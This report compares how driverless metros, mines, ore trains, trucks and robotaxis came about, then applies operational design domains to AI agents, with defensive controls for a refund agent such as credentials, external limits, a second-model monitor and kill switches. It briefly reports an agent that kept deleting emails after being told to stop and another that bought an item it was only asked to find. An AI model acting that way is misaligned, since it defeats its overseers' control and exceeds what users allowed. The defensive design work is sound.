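The recording device that Texas requires should at least help establish what happened. Driverless vehicles must also carry at least the liability cover the law requires for an ordinary vehicle of the same type and use. For most trucks that carry general freight between states, the federal government set the minimum at $750,000 in the 1980s. A serious injury can cost much more, and the motorist then depends on the company having extra insurance or enough money of its own.

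### Britain's insurer pays first

Britain has a simpler rule for the injured person. Under Part 1 (*Automated vehicles*) of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer must pay when a listed automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person has to show that the vehicle caused it, but doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

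The insurer has to pay even if the vehicle was only partly to blame. In the earlier example, the truck's insurer would owe the motorist in the second car the full $1 million, assuming the whole loss came from the injury. It could then claim from the driver who cut in, the software developer or anyone else who would have been liable to the motorist. Someone still has to bring the difficult lawsuit over the software, but an insurer with experts and many similar claims is much better placed to do so than the motorist.

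The insurer pays less under this rule if the injured person was partly at fault, and there is a cap on property damage. The rule doesn't cover the truck itself or its cargo, so a retailer whose furniture is destroyed would need separate insurance. An insurer may refuse to compensate its own policyholder if the accident happened because they didn't install an update they should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay an injured stranger, but may then recover the money from the policyholder.

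The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds rules on who answers to the government. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle's driving safe and legal. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to the law firm CMS in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle that travels without a responsible person inside also needs a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The official notes to the Act, *Policy background* (2024), compare this role to a bus operator's and say it includes maintenance and insurance. For a driverless truck, the software developer might be the self-driving entity and the trucking company the operator. Both must be in good financial standing, which also makes them more likely to be able to pay a claim.

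The 2024 Act also protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. This immunity doesn't cover compensation claims, and it is irrelevant to a truck with an empty cab.

Some insurance arrangements are unfinished. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport expects a fleet's operator to arrange its insurance, while a private vehicle's owner may have to do so. The insurance may also need to cover mistakes by remote staff. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that self-driving entities and operators will need business insurance as well as motor insurance.

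Insurers also need to know whether the software or a person was driving when a crash happened. The department expects vehicles to record when they start and stop driving themselves, when they make an emergency manoeuvre and when they detect a collision. In late 2025 it was still discussing with insurers and manufacturers what data companies must share and how quickly. It was also working on how to compensate people hit by an uninsured automated vehicle.

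No vehicle can be authorised under the 2024 Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles were still a draft in September 2026, when the industry association ITS UK responded to the government's consultation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*. Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare, says the government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027.

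### The European Union's rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), confirms that software counts as a product, which had been in doubt. A person hurt by defective driving software can claim from the truck's manufacturer and, if the software came from another company, from the developer too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer is also liable. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

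The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Suppose a driverless truck runs into a stationary car in clear weather. If the motorist can show that the claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the truck's sensor records. The court presumes that the software was defective if the developer doesn't comply, or if an obvious malfunction caused the crash. If a defect is too technically complex to prove, the motorist may only have to show that it is likely. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

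When several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. An outsider's mistakes don't reduce what they owe. If the driving software in the earlier example was defective, its developer would owe the full $1 million, even though another driver cut in. The developer could then seek contributions from others under national law. The motorist could therefore recover everything in Britain or the EU, but perhaps only $630,000 in Texas.

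Manufacturers remain responsible for the software after they sell the truck. A company can't escape liability by showing that the truck was safe when it left the factory if a later update introduced the defect, or if the company failed to supply a necessary safety update. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence for some products. Developers of machine-learning systems will probably rely on the defence when a truck fails in a way nobody had seen before.

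Companies that convert existing vehicles may be liable as manufacturers. This applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service. Fitting a driverless system to an ordinary truck without the truck maker's consent would very likely count as such a modification.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used solely for business, so a trucking company couldn't use it to recover the cost of its wrecked truck. Claims under other national rules, such as Germany's strict liability for railways, are still possible.

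Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, so trucks and trains already in use stay under the 1985 directive. Both directives normally end a manufacturer's liability after ten years, but trains usually run for longer than that. Paris finished converting Line 1 in 2012, so an injured passenger can no longer use either directive against the maker of the line's original driverless trains and would have to claim against the operator.

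### Has liability delayed driverless vehicles?

It's reasonable to suspect that liability has affected where drivers were removed, because mines and Rio Tinto's ore railway, where one company is responsible for most of the harm, removed them years before highway trucking did. But there are other possible explanations, such as mines and private railways having far fewer members of the public near the vehicles. Fear of lawsuits may have led PACCAR to request observers in Aurora's trucks, but the reason it gave was that the trucks contained its prototype parts.

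Insurers do want clearer rules. Marco Distefano of the insurer AXA told Insurance Times that his company had repeatedly asked the British government for a legal framework. He said the detailed regulations under the 2024 Act would determine how liability is defined and insurance is structured. His comments show that liability matters to insurers, but not that any insurer refused to cover a driverless service or that any company postponed one because the liability rules were unclear.

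Comparing Texas with Britain suggests that liability rules have had less influence on when services start than one might expect. Britain has required insurers to pay first since April 2021, but in September 2026 the government still couldn't authorise vehicles under the 2024 Act because it hadn't settled the safety principles. Aurora launched its driverless trucks in Texas without any special rule on who pays damages.

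Liability could still affect how quickly such services grow. A company with ten trucks can set aside money for a bad crash or buy expensive insurance, but one that wants a thousand needs insurance it can afford. More direct evidence of liability's effect would be an insurer's refusal to cover a fleet, or a contract in which a manufacturer agreed to let its trucks run with nobody on board only after the developer promised to pay for any crash.

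## Which factors separate the driverless cases from the staffed ones?

Liability is only one of several differences between the five industries, and these differences tend to occur together. For example, a mine has a gate, a single owner and a workforce it can train, so it's hard to tell which of the three made driverless trucks possible. The table compares the industries on six factors.

| Factor | Metros | Open-pit mines | Container terminals | Mainline railways | Long-haul trucks |
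|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of access | High, with tunnels, viaducts and platform doors | High, with gates, transponders and training | High in the yard, low at the ship | Low, with level crossings and open country | Very low |
| Ease of stopping safely | Good, except with passengers in a tunnel | Good | Good | Poor, because trains need a long distance and then block the line | Fair, because trucks stop quickly but others may hit them |
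| Owners and operators | Usually one | Usually one | One per terminal, plus visiting ships and trucks | Often several | Many road users, with separate truck makers and developers |
| Who bears losses | Mostly the operator | Mostly the mine owner and its insurer | Mostly the terminal | Train operators, passengers and people near the track | Often strangers, who must then claim from several companies |
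| Who can block or delay it | Transport authorities, regulators and unions | Mainly the safety regulator | Unions and port commissions | National regulators, unions and other operators | States, truck makers and, in California, perhaps unions |
| Saving from removing the human | 15 to 30% of operating costs, by UITP's estimate | Several drivers per truck, and more working hours | Uncertain | Small per tonne, unless trips need several drivers | Up to 44% of operating costs |

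Rio Tinto's ore railway has long braking distances and no walls along the track, so it is like a main line in the first two rows of the table. In the other four rows, it is closer to a mine.

### Does labour cost explain the order?

Driverless service began in mines in 2008, on the ore railway in 2018 and on highways only in 2025. One driver moves about 290 tonnes in a mine, 28,000 tonnes on the ore railway and 20 tonnes on a highway. Highway trucks would therefore have come first if companies had started by removing drivers where each one moved the least freight.

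Payload is a poor measure of labour cost because it leaves out wages, the number of shifts and how far the vehicle travels in a year.

American trucking companies spent $1.028 a mile on drivers' wages and benefits in 2025, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026). The average truck covered 85,991 miles, according to *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), a survey by ATRI, the industry's research institute. Drivers therefore cost about $88,000 per truck per year.

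A mine truck runs almost around the clock, often at a site where the company has to fly its workers in. *Experienced Dump Truck Operator*, a job advertisement for mines in Western Australia's Pilbara region, offered A$54 to A$57 an hour. Suppose a mine staffs a truck for 8,000 hours a year at A$55 an hour, and flights, accommodation and other employment costs add 30%. At 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, the drivers cost about US$370,000 a year. They may have cost twice as much when mines first automated. Fox News' *Robots to kill Australian mining gravy train* reported pay of about US$224,000 for the region's train drivers and similar pay for truck drivers.

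The World Economic Forum's *The future of automated rail transport* (2014) forecast that automating the ore railway would replace more than 500 drivers and save over $100 million a year, or about $1.8 million for each of its 57 trains. That estimate is probably too high, because OHS Career's *Rio's robots drive tension, save money* counted only about 400 train drivers in the region, only some of whom earned around A$240,000. The Western Australian Industrial Relations Commission set a minimum of A$49.90 an hour for contractors' mainline drivers on BHP's railway, or about A$109,000 for a year of 42-hour weeks.

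It is fairer to compare these costs per tonne of freight per kilometre. Business Insider's *Australian mining giant Rio Tinto is using these huge self-driving trucks* reported that the mine trucks moved 20 million tonnes a month, and *Two Aussie mines start moving all their iron ore with driverless trucks* gave the number of trucks as 69. Each truck therefore moved about 290,000 tonnes a month, or 33 loads a day. The table assumes an average haul of 4 km in the mine and 400 km on the railway, and a full load on every highway trip.

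| | Highway truck | Mine truck | Ore train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 20 t | 290 t | 28,000 t |
| Driver cost per vehicle per year | $88,000 | $370,000 | $1.8 million |
| Driver cost per tonne-kilometre | 3.2 cents | 2.7 cents | 0.08 cents |
| First driverless service | 2025 | 2008 | 2018 |

Highway trucks and mine trucks have similar labour costs per tonne-kilometre, because a mine truck is slow, returns empty and waits to load. An average haul of 8 km would halve the mine's cost, but even then labour costs wouldn't explain why mines removed drivers 17 years earlier.

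The saving per vehicle fits the dates better, since a company usually pays for automation vehicle by vehicle. Highway trucks offer the smallest saving and went driverless last. Ore trains offer a larger saving than mine trucks but went driverless later, probably because converting each train cost about $18 million, or roughly ten years of the forecast saving on drivers. Rio Tinto also kept most of its drivers, so it can't have saved the full amount.

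### The value of not stopping

According to Jackson, Rio Tinto's first aim was to shorten each round trip by ending the stops to change drivers. If a 40-hour trip included three one-hour changes, removing them would let the same trains make about 8% more trips and carry an extra 26 million tonnes a year. The Mining and Energy Union values a 28,500-tonne trainload at about $3 million, presumably in Australian dollars. At that price, selling even a tenth of the extra ore would raise revenue by about A$270 million a year, which is more than the forecast saving on drivers, though mining the ore also costs money.

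This depends on the railway being what limited production. Morningstar's *Rio Invests in Infrastructure to Boost Profits* called it the bottleneck shortly before driverless service began. But Rio Tinto shipped 338 million tonnes in 2018 and, according to Sneider, just over 320 million in 2022. The extra capacity has not raised total shipments, perhaps because problems at the mines became the new limit.

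In mines too, driverless trucks save more than wages. *Autonomous Haul System Savings* (Miller and Price, 2016) used cost models to compare the effect of cutting drivers with the gains that large iron-ore mines had reported, and the reported gains were far larger. Rio Tinto (2018) reported that each driverless truck worked 700 extra hours a year. If a truck with a driver works 7,000 hours a year, ten driverless trucks can do the work of eleven trucks with drivers. The OECD cites research suggesting that automation can also cut a mine's fuel use by 10 to 15%.

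High wages can't be necessary, because China has far more driverless mine trucks than Australia and much lower wages. Mining Technology reported that one Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420 of these trucks in July 2025, more than all the mines in Canada combined. Government targets may partly explain why China has so many.

American trucking companies already have a very strong incentive to remove drivers. *Rail-Truck Competition in an Era of Automation Technology* (Burton, 2022) uses an estimate from two earlier studies that driverless operation would cut trucking costs by 29%. The Association of American Railroads, which submitted the paper to argue against the two-person crew rule, had an interest in making driverless trucks look like strong competitors. At 2025 costs, a 29% cut would save nearly $60,000 per truck per year. Truckload carriers had operating margins below 1%, according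 to ATRI, which works out to a profit of roughly $2,000 per truck at most.

Ordinary insurance costs wouldn't cancel this saving. Premiums averaged 10.6 cents a mile in 2025 and would have to rise to more than seven times that level to do so. An insurer might charge that much if it feared the worst crash rate consistent with Aurora's short record, but not if it expected driverless trucks to crash about as often as other trucks.

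Labour savings therefore help to explain why companies want driverless trucks, but not why the trucks arrived so late.

### What changes when one factor changes?

BHP offers the closest comparison with Rio Tinto, because it runs mines and a private ore railway in the same empty region, under the same regulator. Mining Monthly reported that BHP and most other iron-ore miners there had ruled out driverless trains because the benefits wouldn't justify the cost. But BHP was willing to remove drivers from its trucks, and in 2025 it had 360 driverless haul trucks worldwide, more than Rio Tinto's 305. The two companies differed in their estimates of the return on driverless trains.

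Other differences between the two railways, such as their routes, signalling and spare capacity, could explain that estimate. Mining Monthly also noted that taking a loaded train over the region's hills needs careful throttle control, because a mistake can break the train in two, as may have happened before Rio Tinto's 2024 collision.

The large American freight railways are a better comparison for Rio Tinto's railway than a European main line, which has several operators, passengers and many more level crossings. As Burton points out, the American railways own both their tracks and their trains. But their trains still carry two people, and by 2024 none of these railways had tried to introduce a system like AutoHaul. The crew rule can't be the whole reason, because it was only just taking effect that year. American railways also run through towns, exchange trains with each other and have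 crew agreements with unions. Owning both the tracks and the trains may make it easier to remove the driver, but it clearly isn't enough.

At American ports, the biggest difference is in the union contracts. The West Coast contract allows driverless yard vehicles, while the East and Gulf Coast contract appears to ban them. But Los Angeles and Long Beach also form the country's largest container harbour and have little spare land, so automation might have started there even under identical contracts. Most terminals at those two ports are still conventional, so permission alone isn't enough to bring about automation, though a ban can stop it.

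Kodiak's two services in Texas are the closest to a comparison in which only the type of road differs. Both use the same basic software, but by the autumn of 2026 Kodiak ran trucks with no one on board only on private oilfield roads, not on Interstate 45. However, the oilfield trucks also drive more slowly and serve one main customer on familiar routes. Slower trucks might have been able to run without anyone on board on a public road too.

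Aurora has since run trucks with empty cabs on that same interstate, so a private road isn't necessary, though it let Kodiak start earlier with less capable software. Regulation is also a factor, since Aurora must have a safety driver in California but not in Texas. But Aurora has tested for much longer in Texas, so it might not be ready to remove the driver in California even if the state allowed it.

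### Robotaxis on open streets

Driverless vehicles can work without control over who enters their route. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis on city streets, which are open to anyone and full of pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was running in 14 American cities by September 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Aurora had 25 trucks in July.

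Waymo limits where its cars operate, but they share those streets with other people. It expands its operational design domain area by area. In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five metropolitan areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Robotaxis came before highway trucks partly because they can stop more easily. A car at 40 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m, while the highway truck compared earlier needs 95 m from 105 km/h. A fully loaded 36-tonne truck at that speed also has about 100 times the kinetic energy of a 2.5-tonne car at 40 km/h. The car can therefore stop for closer hazards, and a mistake is less likely to kill someone. Stopping in a city street is also usually safer than stopping beside fast traffic, though a stopped car may block an ambulance.

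Labour costs also favour automating taxis. A taxi driver typically carries one or two passengers, and a taxi that works day and night needs several drivers. Similarly, smaller trucks may gain more from automation than larger ones if wages are a larger share of their costs (Wiskich, 2025).

Waymo also differs from the trucking companies in that it runs its own service, had no drivers' contract to renegotiate, and has far more money. Stumpf reports that Waymo raised $5 billion in debt in a single month. Robotaxis show that driverless vehicles don't need closed roads, but they don't show how much of Waymo's lead comes from short stopping distances and how much from spending.

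### Why do airliners keep two pilots?

Several factors favor pilotless airliners. Air traffic controllers decide which aircraft may enter busy airspace, most aircraft there report their positions, and autopilots do most of the flying. But an airliner can't stop when something goes wrong. It has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, which may be two hours away over an ocean, and someone or something has to make good decisions until then.

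Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a smaller step than removing both pilots. During the cruise, one pilot would fly alone for two to two and a half hours while the other slept. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), examined whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study included experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

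Pilots routinely check each other's decisions, but Rutten and colleagues found that current technology can't do this for every task. In one simulator scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the second pilot came back. A sleeping pilot also can't help at once. Earlier research found that thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the pilot at the controls collapses, a colleague in the next seat notices in about 90 seconds on average, while existing sensors were less reliable at detecting the collapse.

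The manufacturers hadn't shared details of their planned systems, so the study couldn't judge whether those systems would fill the gaps. EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). Like the two-person crew rule for American trains, this conclusion puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a crew member.

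The savings are also small. If a pilot costs an airline $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 180 passengers, removing that pilot saves $1.67 per passenger per hour. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit from letting one pilot sleep unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours. Unions oppose the change too. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined a pilots' campaign to keep two pilots in every passenger cockpit, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

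Regulators don't always require two pilots on smaller jets, but they can withdraw permission to fly with one. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let some Cessna Citation jets fly with one pilot under special conditions. It ended this in September 2026, citing safety and widespread failure to follow the conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). A month later, the agency's head supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

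Airliners fit the idea that being able to stop safely matters, but they don't prove it. The small savings from cutting crew, union opposition and the number of people on board would be reasons to keep two pilots even if an aircraft could stop in mid-air. Military drones can't stop in mid-air either, yet they have flown with nobody on board for decades. A drone crash kills no one on board, which suggests that what matters is how much harm a failure does.

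### Which factors are necessary?

All the driverless services described here can usually fail without doing much harm. Metros, mine trucks, yard vehicles, ore trains and robotaxis do this by stopping. Highway trucks can stop too, but at greater risk, which may be one reason they came last. A safe way to fail is the factor most likely to be necessary for driverless operation, at least when a failure could kill many people.

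A driverless vehicle also needs to avoid hitting people, either by operating where there are few of them, as a metro does, or by detecting them in time to stop, as a robotaxi does. Restricted access and good sensors can therefore partly replace each other. Rio Tinto's trains have neither fully restricted access nor fully adequate detection between level crossings, and the company accepts a small risk of hitting someone.

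Permission and an expected profit are, almost by definition, necessary for a transport system to run driverless. The profit can be far in the future, as it is for Aurora. Both can change even if the vehicle doesn't, for example when a union signs a new contract or an old signalling system needs replacing.

The remaining factors mostly affect how quickly driverless operation spreads:

- **A single owner** can change vehicles, routes and rules together. Trucks in Texas manage without one because each truck carries its own sensors and can share the road with vehicles that have no special equipment. A railway may need one more, because trains rely on equipment beside the track. No railway shared by several operators has yet removed its crews.
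- **Concentrated losses** make it easier to price the risk, but Aurora launched in Texas without them.
- **High wages and remote sites** increase the saving. China's coal mines show that high wages aren't essential, and metros operate in the middle of cities.

### How much can so few cases prove?

A single driverless service that runs without a factor shows that the factor isn't necessary, so there is strong evidence that closed roads and high wages aren't necessary. Showing that a factor is necessary is much harder, because the next driverless service might run without it.

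The table has more factors than industries. Even if each factor were a simple yes or no, six factors would allow 64 combinations, and the table covers at most five. A factor could also match the pattern of driverless and staffed industries by chance. If a coin toss decided each entry, a given factor would match one time in 32, and the chance that at least one of the six would match is about 17%. The actual entries are judgements by someone who already knows which industries are driverless, which makes a good match easier to find.

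The industries aren't independent either, because a success in one makes success in another more likely, even if the two have little else in common. Rio Tinto had ten years of experience with driverless trucks when it launched its driverless trains, and Kodiak used its oilfield work to support its highway safety case.

Some of the factors that separate driverless systems from staffed ones change as technology improves. In 2015, every large driverless service ran where the operator controlled access, which was probably necessary with the sensors and software of the time. Better technology has since let robotaxis and highway trucks run without that control. Better sensors could do the same for trains on straight track, but they won't shorten a loaded freight train's stopping distance.

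## How can an operational domain be set and enforced for an AI agent?

A driverless truck's operational design domain (ODD) lists the roads, hours and weather in which it may drive. Most AI agents start without such a list. The same agent might answer a customer's question, rewrite a database or send a payment, depending on its tools, so nobody can test everything it might do. Several researchers have proposed giving each agent its own domain, and most of the ways transport companies enforce a domain have a counterpart in software.

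### From road conditions to tasks and actions

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the ODD from vehicles to AI in general. Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design separately. Khlaaf argues that a company should likewise assess a general model separately for each intended use, because a model that is safe for drafting advertisements may be dangerous when it gives medical advice.

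Khlaaf's domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these to find hazards. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards and rate it again. For an agent that issues refunds to an online shop's customers, they might ask whether it rejects more claims from people who write poor English. Khlaaf stresses that a system can meet its owner's intent and still harm others, as this agent could.

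The method helps a company find hazards but doesn't keep an agent inside its domain. It also doesn't settle how to estimate a hazard's likelihood, which is hard because a model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, comes closer to limits that a computer could enforce. It proposes that a company state, for each agent, how much the agent does without a person, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The statement covers the agent as installed, not the underlying model, because a model that can only read records is much less dangerous than the same model with permission to make payments.

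The draft has five tiers of autonomy, partly adapted from SAE's levels for road vehicles. At T0 the agent only reads and suggests, and at T1 a person starts each action. At T2 it carries out a task in several steps, but a person approves each important step. At T3 it does the whole task and asks for help when unsure. At T4 nobody approves actions in advance, software blocks any action outside the limits, and the system must reach a tested safe state by itself.

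Hsu and colleagues also sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading a record is at the low end, and moving money is near the high end. Judged by its actions alone, an agent that reads records with no supervision is less risky than one that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval. The amount of supervision is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows what the agent can do.

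### A domain for a refund agent

The post *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200* on a Shopify developer forum describes plans for an agent that would issue refunds without a merchant's approval. Suppose an online shop uses such an agent and normally pays 12 refunds an hour, averaging $40 each. The agent's domain could look like this.

| Part of the domain | Setting |
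|---|---|
| Task | Refunds for damaged, missing or returned goods ordered in the past 60 days |
| Tools | Look up an order, read the returns policy, request a refund to the original card, pass a case to a person |
| Data | The orders and messages of the customer making the claim, without full card numbers |
| Amounts | Up to $200 per refund, never more than the customer paid, and at most 50 refunds an hour |
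| Hours | 8 am to 8 pm, when staff are on duty |
| Exit conditions | A larger claim, signs of fraud, a legal threat, an untested language, conflicting order records or three rejected payments in a row |
| Safe state | No new refunds, pending refunds on hold, and open cases passed to staff with a record of what the agent has done |

Some exit conditions concern a single case, which the agent passes to a person before moving on to the next. Others, such as three rejected payments in a row, suggest a fault in the agent itself, so the whole system should enter its safe state.

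The domain also has to cover what the agent may promise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had misinformed a customer about discounted bereavement fares. The shop could reduce this risk by having the agent quote the returns policy word for word.

Separate limits can still leave gaps. The settings above allow a $190 refund on day 58, even if nearly all the claims the shop has ever handled were small and recent. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that domains are often incomplete because experts can't foresee how conditions interact. Their method builds the domain from recorded cases. Each recorded case *i* gives a new case a closeness score *α*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the scores combine as

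*α* = 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…(1 − *α*ₙ).

If two past claims have scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest are too different to count, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent could handle the new claim, but a claim with a total of 0.2 would go to a person. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an aviation problem. A shop would need to be more careful, because its records only show which claims staff paid, and some of those decisions may have been wrong.

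An agent can also make mistakes inside its domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied software that finds runways in photographs. Their paper, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguishes leaving the domain from two other problems: inputs unlike the training data, and inputs that look ordinary but that the model still gets wrong. A $30 claim at noon for last week's order is within every limit, but the agent may still misjudge a photograph of a lamp that the customer says is broken. The domain limits the loss from such a mistake but doesn't prevent it.

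### Three layers of checks

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home.

- **The user layer** checks the plan against instructions and rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
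- **The operational layer** checks whether current conditions are inside the domain. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- **The functional layer** controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has an *assume-guarantee contract*, which means that it delivers a stated result with a stated probability if certain conditions hold. The result of one layer is the condition that the next requires. For the refund agent, the user layer would check that the refund matches the claim and the returns policy. The operational layer would check that staff are on duty and the order records are up to date, and the functional layer would check the payment as it goes out.

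If the layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three work is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, even when one failure makes another more likely. At 99% each, that is at least 97%, because the three 1% failure rates add up to at most 3%. The shop pays 144 refunds in a 12-hour day, so about four a day could break at least one condition. A strong layer can't make up for a weak one, since even a perfect payment check won't detect that the agent has refunded the wrong order.

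In practice nobody knows these probabilities. Standard statistical methods don't directly apply because each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones. A company also needs new estimates whenever it changes the model. The claim that three layers are the minimum is more convincing for a robot than for a refund agent, which could check both conditions and amounts at the moment of payment.

The operational layer can also adjust what Bensalem and colleagues call the "autonomy envelope", which consists of the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and how long it may run before a checkpoint. If the order database is slow and may be out of date, the layer could cut the refund limit from $200 to $50. If the database fails completely, the layer could trigger the minimal risk condition.

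### Fences and brakes in software

An isolated computing environment is the closest equivalent to a fence around a container yard. The refund agent could run in one that connects only to the order system, the payment service and the queue for human staff. Its credential, the digital key that identifies it to those systems, would let it use only the four tools in its domain and would expire after an hour. The agent then couldn't change prices or read other customers' orders, whatever it decided to do. Isolation can fail, so the shop needs other limits too.

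United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* recommends starting an agent with the minimum access it needs and blocking risky actions with controls outside the model, rather than telling the model to ask for permission. Over a long task, a model may misinterpret that instruction or override it to solve a problem.

Automatic train protection also runs outside the driving software, and a payment service can likewise check refunds from outside the agent. It checks each request against the $200 limit, the original payment, the time of day and the number of refunds in the past hour. If a customer persuades the agent to refund $5,000, the payment service rejects the request without having to analyze the conversation. It should count refunds from all copies of the agent together, since ten copies with separate limits could pay out ten times as much.

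Fixed rules work well for limiting amounts but not for blocking actions that are hard to define in advance. Some companies use a second AI model to check those actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a check for the company's coding agent. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

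Anthropic's check caught 89% of dangerous commands in a test. If each dangerous command has an independent 11% chance of getting through, then at least one of ten in separate sessions would get through about 69% of the time. By contrast, a correctly programmed $200 limit on refunds stops every larger refund. The software developer Willison (2026) thinks the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

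### Pausing and undoing

A driverless truck can reach a safe state by stopping on the shoulder. The refund agent can do so by making no more payments, but telling it to stop may not be enough. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* cites an agent that kept deleting a security researcher's emails despite explicit instructions to stop. The shop should therefore be able to cancel the agent's credential, so that the payment service rejects its requests even if it keeps sending them.

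Pausing prevents further losses but doesn't recover money that has already gone out. *Rollback*, or restoring an earlier state, is easy for a document with saved versions and hard for a payment. The shop can make refunds easier to reverse by holding each one for 30 minutes, during which staff can cancel it at no cost. Hsu and colleagues class payments as irreversible but transactions with a cancellation period as partly reversible. Few customers would notice the delay, because card refunds usually take days.

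Staff also need to know which refunds to cancel. Luitel (2026) describes an agent that orders a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer, the AI provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none of those records links the charge to the task. The refund agent's log should therefore connect each payment to the customer's claim and to the rule that allowed it.

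Restarting is also risky, as it was for the mine trucks that moved off while workers were nearby. If the agent loses its connection just after sending a refund, it may have no record of whether the payment went through and may send it again. Liu recommends designing actions so that repeating them has no further effect. The shop can do this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service reject duplicates. Before restarting the agent, a person should also find out why it stopped.

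### How much could the agent lose before anyone noticed?

Suppose a fault or a fraudster makes the agent issue refunds as fast as its limits allow. The most the shop can lose before someone stops it is

maximum undetected loss = limit per refund × refunds per hour × hours until detection.

If an agent can issue 50 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and a problem takes two hours to detect, the most it could lose is $200 × 50 × 2 = $20,000. The actual loss would be lower because some of the refunds would be legitimate. If the agent also ran overnight and nobody checked it for 12 hours, the maximum would be $120,000, which is a good reason to run it only when staff are working.

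Halving any of the three factors halves the loss, but some are easier to cut than others.

| Change | Calculation | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 × 50 × 2 h | $20,000 |
| Hold each refund for 30 minutes | $200 × 50 × 1.5 h | $15,000 |
| Cut the limit per refund to $100 | $100 × 50 × 2 h | $10,000 |
| Cut the rate to 20 an hour | $200 × 20 × 2 h | $8,000 |
| Add a total limit of $1,000 an hour | $1,000 × 2 h | $2,000 |
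| Detect the problem in 10 minutes | $200 × 50 × ⅙ h | About $1,700 |

Faster detection cuts the loss most. It also has little effect on ordinary customers, whereas a lower limit sends more claims to staff and a lower rate causes delays on busy days. If the shop combines ten-minute detection with the 30-minute hold, staff can cancel every refund before any money leaves.

An automatic alarm could make detection this fast. The agent normally pays about two refunds every ten minutes, but a runaway agent would pay about eight. If refunds arrive at random, an alarm set at eight per ten minutes would go off falsely only about once every two weeks. Like the speed limit in train protection, the alarm doesn't have to identify the cause.

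The total limit of $1,000 an hour is nearly as effective and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Normal refunds come to $480 an hour, so the limit would rarely block them, though staff might have to raise it after Christmas or a product recall.

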